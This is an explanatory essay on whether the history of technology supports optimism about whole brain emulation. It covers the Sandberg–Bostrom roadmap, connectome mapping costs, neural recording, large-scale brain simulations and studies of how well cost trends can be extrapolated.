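# Does the history of technology support optimism about brain emulation?

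## What is brain emulation, and why is the history of technology used to argue about it?

Brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Popular writers usually call this "uploading" and have a human brain in mind, but researchers start with worms, fish and fruit flies.

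The terms of the debate come largely from a May 2007 workshop at Oxford University and the roadmap that followed it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) called the project formidable, but thought its goal was clear and apparently achievable through "extrapolations of current technology". That view largely explains why people cite the history of technology when they argue about brain emulation. How earlier extrapolations turned out is evidence if the remaining work is mostly extrapolation, but the record of cheaper genome sequencing and denser computer chips is much weaker evidence if the work includes a discovery that nobody has yet made.

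### Emulation and simulation

The parts that matter in most of these plans are neurons (nerve cells) and synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another). Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives counts of 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, 140,000 in a fruit fly, about 70 million in a mouse and about 86 billion in a human. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them.

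The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means reproducing the low-level functions of one machine or program in another. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

They give a stricter version too. Describe a system by its state x(t), a rule f that turns the present state and the input I into the next state, and a function g that turns the state into an output O:

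x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition rules out a model whose outputs match only because of the form of G.

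Chaos makes this definition hard to satisfy. Two copies of a chaotic system that start in almost the same state eventually behave in unrelated ways, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passed would do things the original person might have done, but it would not have to predict what that person actually does.

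Seventeen years later, a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), kept the distinction and tightened it. The report uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, though, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

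They also define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that includes nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome, distinguishes a range of cell types, treats each neuron as at least a simple spiking unit, and runs on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, and its faithfulness must still be measured separately. The standard is partly a convention. In the full text, a model counts as "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons, while Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same survey, ask for 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.

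A model needs more than size to count as an emulation. Schons reports that in 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times coarser than a cell, so by the survey's criteria the model is a simulation.

### What the work would involve

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the task into three capabilities. The first is recording what neurons do in a living animal, either with electrodes or with microscopes and a fluorescent indicator that makes neurons glow when active.

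The second is mapping structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians chemically fix the dead tissue, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The third is building and running the model. Each neuron becomes a set of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how fast it recovers after firing or how strong a given synapse is. The connectome determines which equations feed into which, and the recordings help set the parameters. Modellers can then test the model against recordings they didn't use to fit it, or give it a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. In Schons's account, progress on this third capability is limited by the other two. A single chip from the 1980s could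 run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times what the worm needs, but there is still no great model of the worm because nobody has the data to set its parameters.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 list instead covered scanning, interpretation and simulation, and did not make recording from living brains a separate main capability. They considered it an open question how much of a neuron's function an image could reveal. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe inferring function from structure as unsolved, and they treat recordings as indispensable because connectivity alone does not reveal how a neuron behaves. The requirements can therefore change while the field is working on them, which is a problem for extrapolations that assume a fixed target.

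The roadmap also breaks success into levels, so that people who disagree about emulation can at least say which achievement they mean.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each low-level object |
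| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with the right kind of basic activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like that of the scanned brain than that of any other brain |

A sixth tier covers filling a person's social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list these for completeness but mostly don't discuss them. They also point out that levels 1 and 2 are not strictly emulations. A complete mouse connectome would be a large step towards level 2, but it would not be a running simulation.

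### How much detail, and how much understanding

Modelling every atom in a brain is not feasible. Emulation therefore depends on scale separation, which means that a modeller can get large-scale behaviour right without modelling the finest details. For example, NECSI's *Separation of scales* notes that the Earth's internal structure averages out to a point for an astronomer tracking its orbit around the sun.

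Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser and a computer as examples of systems with a gap between scales. Inside a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a physicist can accurately simulate the growth and decay of the laser's modes using only large-scale quantities. In a computer, the electric currents and the logical operations occur at different scales, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore the currents. Their counterexample is turbulent fluid, which has no such gap, and nobody can predict its large-scale flow without also simulating the small-scale flow.

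In a brain, the gap might lie at the synapse, so that a simple rule for how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the chemistry underneath. It might also lie lower, between individual molecules and their concentrations. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants chose a level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of small molecules inside cell compartments. Coarser models require more understanding of the brain but less computing power than finer ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no gap exists at any workable level, and they mention one reason for concern, which is that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's sensory decision. Whether brains have the gap has to be determined by experiment.

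The roadmap's other large assumption is that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole. An emulator would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but not a theory of why a patch of cortex is organised the way it is. For example, if synchronised oscillations across the brain help to bind a perception together, a correct model of the neurons would produce those oscillations even if the modeller had never heard of them.

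Sandberg and Bostrom do not take this assumption to its extreme. Somebody still has to know which data are relevant and understand enough about higher-level brain function to tell whether the model is working. But comparisons with other technologies rely mainly on this assumption, because it turns a question about the mind into one about reading, tracing and computing, whose prices and speeds people can plot.

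### Two arguments

The optimistic argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Genomes, proteins and computer chips once looked too complex to read, predict or design, and people mastered them.
2. The costs and speeds that matter for brain emulation are improving, and they will go on improving.
3. Brains are hard in the same way as those earlier cases, mainly because they are large.
4. So people will master brains too.

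Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was using a version of this argument by the start of the century. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he described a "grand project" to reverse-engineer the brain and compared it to the Genome Project. He added that scientists had most of the genome's raw data but had not fully reverse-engineered it. That concession weakens the comparison, because the precedent would then support expecting a scan or database of the brain, which is far less than a running emulation. Advocates tend to argue for the first two premises and leave the third unstated, though most of the disagreement is about the third.

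The sceptical argument is shorter.

1. Nobody can see how to emulate a brain.
2. What nobody can see how to do will not happen.
3. So brain emulation will not happen.

This is the argument from incredulity. Sceptics rarely put it so baldly, and usually combine it with better arguments. In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's estimate, based on the size of the compressed genome, that the information behind the brain's design would fit into about a million lines of code. In a post that Gizmodo ran as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers argued that the genome does not contain the brain's design at all. He said the brain takes shape during development through interactions between cells, "of which we understand only a tiny fraction". His claim about the genome is a definite causal one, and it may well refute the estimate. His remark about how little we understand is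 closer to incredulity, and it has less force against the roadmap's proposal, because someone who scans an adult brain does not have to know how it grew.

Kurzweil answered that he had offered the genome as a measure of information, not as a method. Myers still objected, in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), that phrases like "exponentially increasing" are "not informative". He has a point, since we can't predict a date from a rate of improvement without knowing how much improvement is still needed.

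Schons has found both arguments persuasive at different times. He recalls finding brain emulation "absurd" in 2023, after reading an estimate that proofreading a single mouse connectome would cost billions of dollars. He changed his mind after a year of research, citing three technical breakthroughs and "other trendlines", and now thinks his readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer.

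### Three claims about feasibility

People who argue about whether brain emulation is "feasible" are often arguing about different things.

One claim is that emulation is possible in principle. It usually rests on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If brain activity is such a process, a computer can reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this does not make the computation practical. A critic writing in The New Atlantis also considers possibility in principle, trying to make the project's underlying premises explicit before asking whether anyone could carry it out.

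Another claim is that emulation is achievable at a cost a society might pay. That depends almost entirely on the level of detail required. The roadmap estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations per second for a network of spiking neurons, and about 10^43 for a model that follows individual molecules. In *Everything and more*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) separates the two claims, crediting the computational theory of mind with making emulation look feasible in principle and progress in connectomics with making it look feasible in practice. He sees no a priori bar to emulation for anyone who thinks the mind is physical, but considers it out of reach in the short term if a faithful copy needs molecule-for-molecule detail.

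The last claim adds a date, which requires a forecast of how fast costs will fall. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, a million dollars would buy enough processing power for the spiking network in 2019 and for the molecular model in 2111. These dates cover only the hardware. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) combined hardware estimates with guesses about scanning and neuroscience, and gave a 50% chance of emulation before 2064 "if it ever arrives". Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* cites this result without the condition, as 50% confidence that emulation will arise by 2064. But in a fifth of Sandberg's scenarios the hardware never becomes good enough, which lowers the model's unconditional figure to about 40%. The model also assumes that the neuroscience has a solution.

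Precedents and trends can inform estimates of when brain emulation might arrive and what it might cost. They cannot establish that it is possible in principle, because the fact that people learned to read genomes has no bearing on whether brains have scale separation. Arguments from incredulity make a different mistake when they conclude that there will never be a route to emulation because none is visible today. A sceptic need not reason this way. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) criticises Kurzweil but predicts that brain modelling will eventually succeed, and calls the genome project an excellent example of progress that surprises people who think linearly.

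Not every part of the work has a precedent. Sandberg regarded scanning as basically engineering, so he was willing to borrow a timescale of about ten years from the human genome effort. His guesses for how long it would take to turn a scan into a working model were spread three times as widely. He doubted that anyone could do better, because researchers won't know which past projects that problem resembles until it is too late for the comparison to help.

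## How fast are brain scanning, recording and simulation improving?

Of the three capabilities that emulation needs, mapping has the clearest route to a whole mammalian brain. Its cost per neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the 1980s, and most of the remaining cost is human labour that software is starting to replace. Recording has also improved a great deal, but the best recordings still collect hundreds or thousands of times less data per second than recording a whole mouse brain would require. Simulations have matched the human brain in number of neurons, though not necessarily by other measures.

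### How researchers map a brain

Microscopists image brain tissue in extremely thin layers because, in a thick sample, each nerve fibre blurs into the ones above and below it. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to image such layers. In the first, a machine cuts the tissue into sections about a thousandth the thickness of a hair and collects them on flexible tape for imaging. In the second, called block-face imaging, an electron microscope scans the top surface of an intact block, a machine removes that surface, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

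The MICrONS project cut one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex into 28,000 slices and imaged each one (The New York Times, 2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times that volume. A lost or damaged slice breaks every fibre that ran through it. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, say nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

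Researchers have wanted to automate the next step, tracing, for more than fifty years. In International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, the biologist Gerry Rubin recalls that when he arrived as a student at Britain's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in 1971, his colleagues had bought a giant computer to assemble the worm's connectome. After about two years they realised it was far too weak, and went back to tracing neurons by hand with coloured markers on photographic prints. Today neural networks, trained to recognise cell membranes from images annotated by people, do almost all of the tracing.

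The networks still split one neuron into several fragments or merge two neurons into one. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, which has many more branches.

The fly figure is consistent with the time proofreading actually took. At 20 to 30 minutes per neuron, proofreading the brain's 140,000 neurons would take between 22 and 34 person-years. The FlyWire Consortium, which published the connectome of a female fly's brain in 2024, spent an estimated 33 person-years on proofreading, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. In September 2025, *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues) still described manual annotation as the bottleneck for mapping larger connectomes and for mapping several brains of the same kind to compare them.

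### The cost per neuron

| Brain | Cost per neuron | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | about $16,500 | Whole process |
| Fly or larval zebrafish, recent | about $100 | Whole process |
| Rodent, recent | about $1,000 | Proofreading alone |
| Mouse, for a $1 billion project | $10 | Whole process (target) |
| Human, for a $1 billion project | $0.01 | Whole process (target) |

The cost fell from $16,500 to $100, a factor of 165, in roughly four decades, so it halved about every five years. That rate is based on very few data points. Zanichelli and colleagues built the series from best estimates for three large projects (on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish) and experts' views of current costs, all in 2025 dollars. The sources also differ slightly on the latest point. Schons gives the $100 figure for small organisms such as fruit flies, while Zanichelli and colleagues give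 it for recent larval zebrafish projects.

The larger problem is that some neurons take much more work than others. Based on Schons's proofreading times, a large mouse neuron takes at least 80 times as long to proofread as a fly neuron. A falling cost per neuron in small animals therefore can't be applied to mammals without adjustment. The rodent figure in the table is higher than the fly figure, even though the rodent figure leaves out slicing, imaging and tracing.

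A comparison within one species avoids this difficulty because the job is the same each time. Jain and Lichtman note that the first worm connectome took a decade, and that by 2021 researchers had completed eight more in two years, a fortyfold speedup. Over the 35 years between the two publications, speed doubled every six or seven years on average, which is slower than the cost series suggests.

The table's per-neuron targets for a $1 billion project are the budget divided by the number of neurons, rounded. To meet them, the cost per neuron would have to be about 100 times lower for a mouse brain, and about 100,000 times lower for a human brain, than rodent proofreading alone costs now.

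### What has been mapped so far

Complete synapse-level connectomes still exist only for small animals, though two notable ones were published in 2026. In June, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of an adult female fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that serves as its spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that the fly has about 160,000 neurons.

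In September the Janelia Research Campus and Google followed with a map of a male fruit fly's brain, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented on Google's blog in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives the number of neurons as 166,700. The map took about four years and repeated checks by human proofreaders, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. It is less new than its date suggests, because Zanichelli and colleagues had listed the male nervous system as fully proofread a year earlier.

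The larval zebrafish is the next animal in line. Schons expected its connectome in 2026, but the Portuguese-language article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* (2026) reported that researchers were still building it in September.

The largest densely reconstructed sample of a mammal's brain is still the MICrONS cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of a mouse brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of it. Payne and colleagues say that comprehensively tracing about 1,500 of the neurons took years and over a million manual corrections, or nearly 700 per neuron. A similar sample of human cortex holds about 16,000 identified neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them. The US National Institutes of Health has funded a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

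### What a whole mouse brain would cost

The usual reference point is *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 study by Wellcome, a British research charity. It recommended a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years and estimated that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, at a cost of $7 billion to $21 billion. Imaging would add $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for five years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapted Wellcome's estimate and included another $800 million for aligning and tracing the images.

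Even this baseline is uncertain. Wellcome's figures imply a proofreading cost of $100 to $300 per mouse neuron, but Schons's figure of $1,000 per rodent neuron would bring the total cost to $70 billion.

Schons's own 2026 estimates for the whole job are far lower. Early in his essay, he describes a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Later, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one tens of millions, assuming that proofreading will be "basically automated". He makes a simple extrapolation from those figures to about $100 billion for a first human connectome. The drop from Wellcome's estimate depends on three technologies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

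PATHFINDER is a system for tracing neurons that Google Research released in 2025. Before it joins two fragments, a neural network trained on thousands of human-verified neurons scores how much the combined shape looks like a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins. In tests on the axons (output fibres) in a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER cut errors about tenfold. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

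The tenfold cut in errors was measured, but the 80-fold saving also depends on an assumption about how slow proofreading was before. Schons gives the proofreading rate with PATHFINDER as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,600 person-years. Google Research's 2026 method for training such systems on synthetic neurons removed 4.4% of reconstruction errors, which Google equates to 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the total is also about 3,600 person-years. This is about 28 times less than Wellcome's 100,000, which is a large saving but well short of 80-fold.

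**Expansion microscopy** enlarges brain tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its structures. Technicians embed the tissue in a polymer that swells, like the absorbent material in nappies, and pulls the structures apart. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, and they can show coloured labels for particular proteins. The labels matter because electron micrographs show very little about the receptors, ion channels and chemical signals that determine how a neuron behaves.

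Researchers have demonstrated high-resolution and whole-brain light microscopy separately, but not together. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, reconstructed brain tissue from light-microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best protocols now resolve about 20 nanometres, which is fine enough for dense tracing in mouse cortex. Other groups have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution. Imaging an entire mouse brain at the finer resolution is still a projection, as is Payne's claim that doing so would cost a tenth as much as with electron microscopy.

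**Protein barcodes** make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, the non-profit that develops them, injects a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 distinguishable proteins. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so the neuron fills with its own combination of proteins. Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 combinations. After expanding the tissue fivefold, the team stains and images it in seven rounds to read the combinations. Tracing software can then use them to tell neighbouring neurons apart and reconnect fragments of the same neuron across a gap.

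In the 2025 pilot, Payne and colleagues traced barcoded neurons eight times further before the first error than they could without barcodes, using single-colour images from the same kind of microscope. The pilot did not include a comparison with the best tracing from electron microscopy. About 80% of the cells had a unique barcode. The sample measured 10 million cubic microns, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. E11 Bio's larger claims, a hundredfold cut in cost and mapping a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029, are plans from Payne's 2024 roadmap.

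Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how much of the new estimate rests on demonstrated gains.

| Step | Wellcome, 2023 | With newer methods | Basis for the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million | Payne's projected tenfold saving |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | $8–80 million | Payne's projected 10- to 100-fold saving |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | about $250 million | PATHFINDER's rate, at $70,000 per person-year |

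The $70,000 is Wellcome's lower cost divided by its person-years. If only the proofreading figure changes, the total is about $1.3 billion. If Payne's projected savings are also achieved, it is about $300 million, in line with the higher of Schons's two estimates. Reaching $100 million would require proofreading to become several times cheaper again. The calculation is also optimistic, because it applies a proofreading rate that PATHFINDER achieved on electron-microscope images to light-microscope images. It omits storage costs too. Payne says keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so a project would have to compress the data as it arrived.

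### Recording living brains

Recording is commonly measured by multiplying the number of neurons observed at once by the number of samples per second from each. Zanichelli and colleagues cap the sampling rate at 200 per second, and Schons uses the same rate to calculate what recording a whole brain would require.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per neuron per second | Total samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
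| Electrodes, 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Optical imaging of mouse cortex, now | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
| Whole worm, needed | 300 | 200 | 60,000 |
| Whole fly, needed | 140,000 | 200 | 28 million |
| Whole mouse, needed | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human, needed | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

On these numbers, recording has improved 20,000-fold since the 1980s and must improve another 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human. Schons reports a thousandfold improvement because he rounds the current total to a million samples per second, although a million cells sampled 20 times per second give 20 million. That rate of 20 may be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues put typical rates for calcium imaging, the optical method used to record this many cells, at 1 to 30 samples per second. At one sample per second, the total would be a million, and the remaining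 gap would be 14,000-fold for a mouse and about 17 million-fold for a human.

Published growth rates vary as well. In the web edition of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues say that data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, but in the full report they describe a hundredfold gain in recording bandwidth since 2008, which is closer to fifteenfold per decade. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that the number of neurons researchers can record had risen about a hundredfold in 25 years, or roughly sixfold per decade. These rates are based on different measures and periods, and projections from them differ greatly after a few decades.

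Samples per second also overstate how close the field is to recording a whole brain. The current total is over 300 times what a worm's 300 neurons would need, yet nobody has recorded every neuron in a worm. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons when the worm is immobilised and less than a third when it can crawl. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. Being able to record a million cells in a mouse held still therefore doesn't make it possible to record every neuron in a moving worm.

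No method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Recordings of larval zebrafish come closest, at about 80%. Most of these recordings last minutes or hours, and calcium imaging is too slow to detect individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can detect them, but only from several thousand neurons at most, and each electrode damages the tissue it passes through. Voltage imaging, a newer optical method, can also resolve single spikes. Since 2008 it has gone from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands, though so far only for short periods.

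The most useful recordings for emulation come from an animal whose brain researchers then map, because a modeller can match each neuron's activity to its wiring. A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google has done this for a larval zebrafish. After hundreds of attempts, the researchers recorded 70,000 neurons while the fish performed behavioural tasks and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost over $10 million since 2019, and most of the labour has gone into proofreading.

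Scaling this up to a mouse poses different problems from scaling up a connectome. Fixed tissue can be imaged over several years, but a living brain has to be kept alive during recording, and light reaches only a limited depth into it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future, and suggest that researchers learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules instead. If researchers learn to do this, the 700-fold gap in the table will matter much less.

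### Simulating at human scale

Fudan University's 2024 model, which has 86 billion neurons, shows how much hardware has improved. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at 1/120th of real-time speed. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity, which implies around ten hours of computing.

The delay came mainly from communication between processors. Neurons simulated on one processor have to signal to neurons on others, but the cables can carry only so much data, so the processors spent much of their time waiting. Memory is the other constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10^14 operations per second, which a single high-end GPU can supply. But it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, and their example GPU has 288 gigabytes. Schons estimates that a simulation would need about 20 GPUs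 for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, and he expects communication delays to slow the human version as they did the Fudan model.

Brain emulation therefore does not have to wait for a computer large enough to hold a human-sized network of simple neurons. That is real progress in computing, but the neuron count does not measure how accurate the wiring is. The Fudan team extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

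Zanichelli and colleagues instead score brain models from zero to three on each of ten dimensions. These include the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, whether connections change with experience, and the complexity of the resulting behaviour. No model scores highly on all ten, and some features don't appear in any model. The 2024 fly model from Berkeley has only 140,000 neurons, about 600,000 times fewer than the Fudan run, but it uses a real fly's wiring, and its developers compared its activity with recordings from real flies. In those two respects it is much closer to an emulation. Mouse brain models with more biological detail cover only parts of the brain, such as the 230,000 neurons of visual cortex that the Allen Institute cites.

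Neuron count also doesn't show how much a modeller has to find out. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable parameters, which comes to between 8.6 trillion and 860 trillion for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that more than one set of parameter values often fits passive recordings equally well. To tell those sets apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off in a living animal and see how the others respond.

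## How far can technology trends be extrapolated?

Current rates of improvement in brain mapping and recording imply dates for future milestones only if those rates continue. Researchers have used past data on dozens of technologies to test how often such rates continue, and their results support forecasts of ten or twenty years with wide margins of error. At the pace of the past four decades, an affordable human connectome is about 70 years away. That forecast is much longer, and the cost data behind it are far sparser than the data used in the tests.

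### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters mostly rely on two formulas. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but its general form applies to any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

y(t) = B · e^(−mt)

Here y(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit after t years, B is the initial cost, e is about 2.718 and m is the yearly rate of decline. The halving time is 0.69 divided by m, so a cost halves about every seven years when m = 0.1.

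Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs, and it replaces time with experience:

y = B · x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production (the total number of units made so far), B is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly costs fall with experience. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

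Under Moore's law, cost falls over time regardless of how much is produced, while under Wright's law it falls only as cumulative production grows. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production is x = A · e^(gt), where A is its starting level and g is its growth rate, then Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = wg, where m is the rate at which cost falls in Moore's law and w is the exponent in Wright's law. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production for almost every technology they studied.

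### How well past forecasts would have done

Nagy and colleagues collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. To test a formula, they fitted it to the data available by some earlier year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, called hindcasting, is a much harder test than drawing a line through data the forecaster has already seen.

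Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many industries besides computing, though usually at a slower rate. Bill Gates had called such improvement rare and said that computing had spoiled people.

They measured each error as the square root of the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and forecast costs. On that scale the typical error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. If their logarithms are to base 10, as their examples imply, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years, nearly 3 after twenty and 7 after thirty.

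Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law in which each year's cost equals last year's cost, plus the average change, plus a random shock (all in logarithms). The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. Using only six years of data at a time, they made over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. In its simplest form, their formula for the expected squared error is approximately

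K² · (τ + τ²/n)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and n is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/n term comes from having estimated the rate of decline slightly wrongly, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back.

The squared errors Farmer and Lafond observed were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for that, the formula matched the observed errors well at nearly all horizons. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast.

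*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to Wright's law with data on 51 products. Wright's law performed about as well as Moore's law, even though the test used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to guess. Forecasts of how widely people will use a technology are uncertain as well. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for world solar generation in 2050, a 16-fold range for a technology with an unusually good record.

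These margins are large, but expert opinion is not obviously a safer guide. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) point out that people could have predicted cheap solar and wind power much earlier by extrapolating past costs. The few who did received little attention. Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

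### Which technologies the tests left out

Both main studies probably make forecasting look easier than it is. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, so a product that failed after three years would not qualify.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. They judged this from each complete series, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. The effect on their results may be modest, because several of the 13 are commodities such as crude oil and maize, which few people would expect to follow Moore's law, and because removing various other datasets changed the basic results little.

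A more serious limit for brain emulation is that the tests measure only how reliably working products get cheaper, because a technology that never worked has no price history. Fly connectomes exist, so the cost of mapping a neuron is at least the right kind of quantity to extrapolate. But nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any brain, so there is no cost per emulation to put into either formula.

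### Extrapolating the cost per neuron

The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2024, which is 7.4 halvings, or one every 5.2 years. Reaching the target of $0.01 per neuron for a $1 billion human connectome would require a further 10,000-fold fall, or 13.3 halvings. At the same rate, that would take 69 years, until about 2093.

The answer is very different if brain mapping improves as fast as DNA sequencing did. The cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 1.2 years between 2001 and 2022, according to data from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. At that pace, the cost of mapping would fall about 10,000-fold (13.3 halvings) in about 16 years.

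Few technologies have improved that quickly. Of the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, only DNA sequencing and hard disks halved in cost every 1.2 years or faster. Only five improved faster than neuron mapping has so far (sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes), while solar modules took about seven years per halving. A forecast of 16 years therefore assumes that mapping will move from the upper part of the range to the top and stay there.

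The cost of sequencing also fell at varying rates. The decline suddenly became much faster in January 2008, when NHGRI's sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines. In Farmer and Lafond's 13 years of data, the cost halved about every ten months, so the slower average up to 2022 suggests that progress later slowed.

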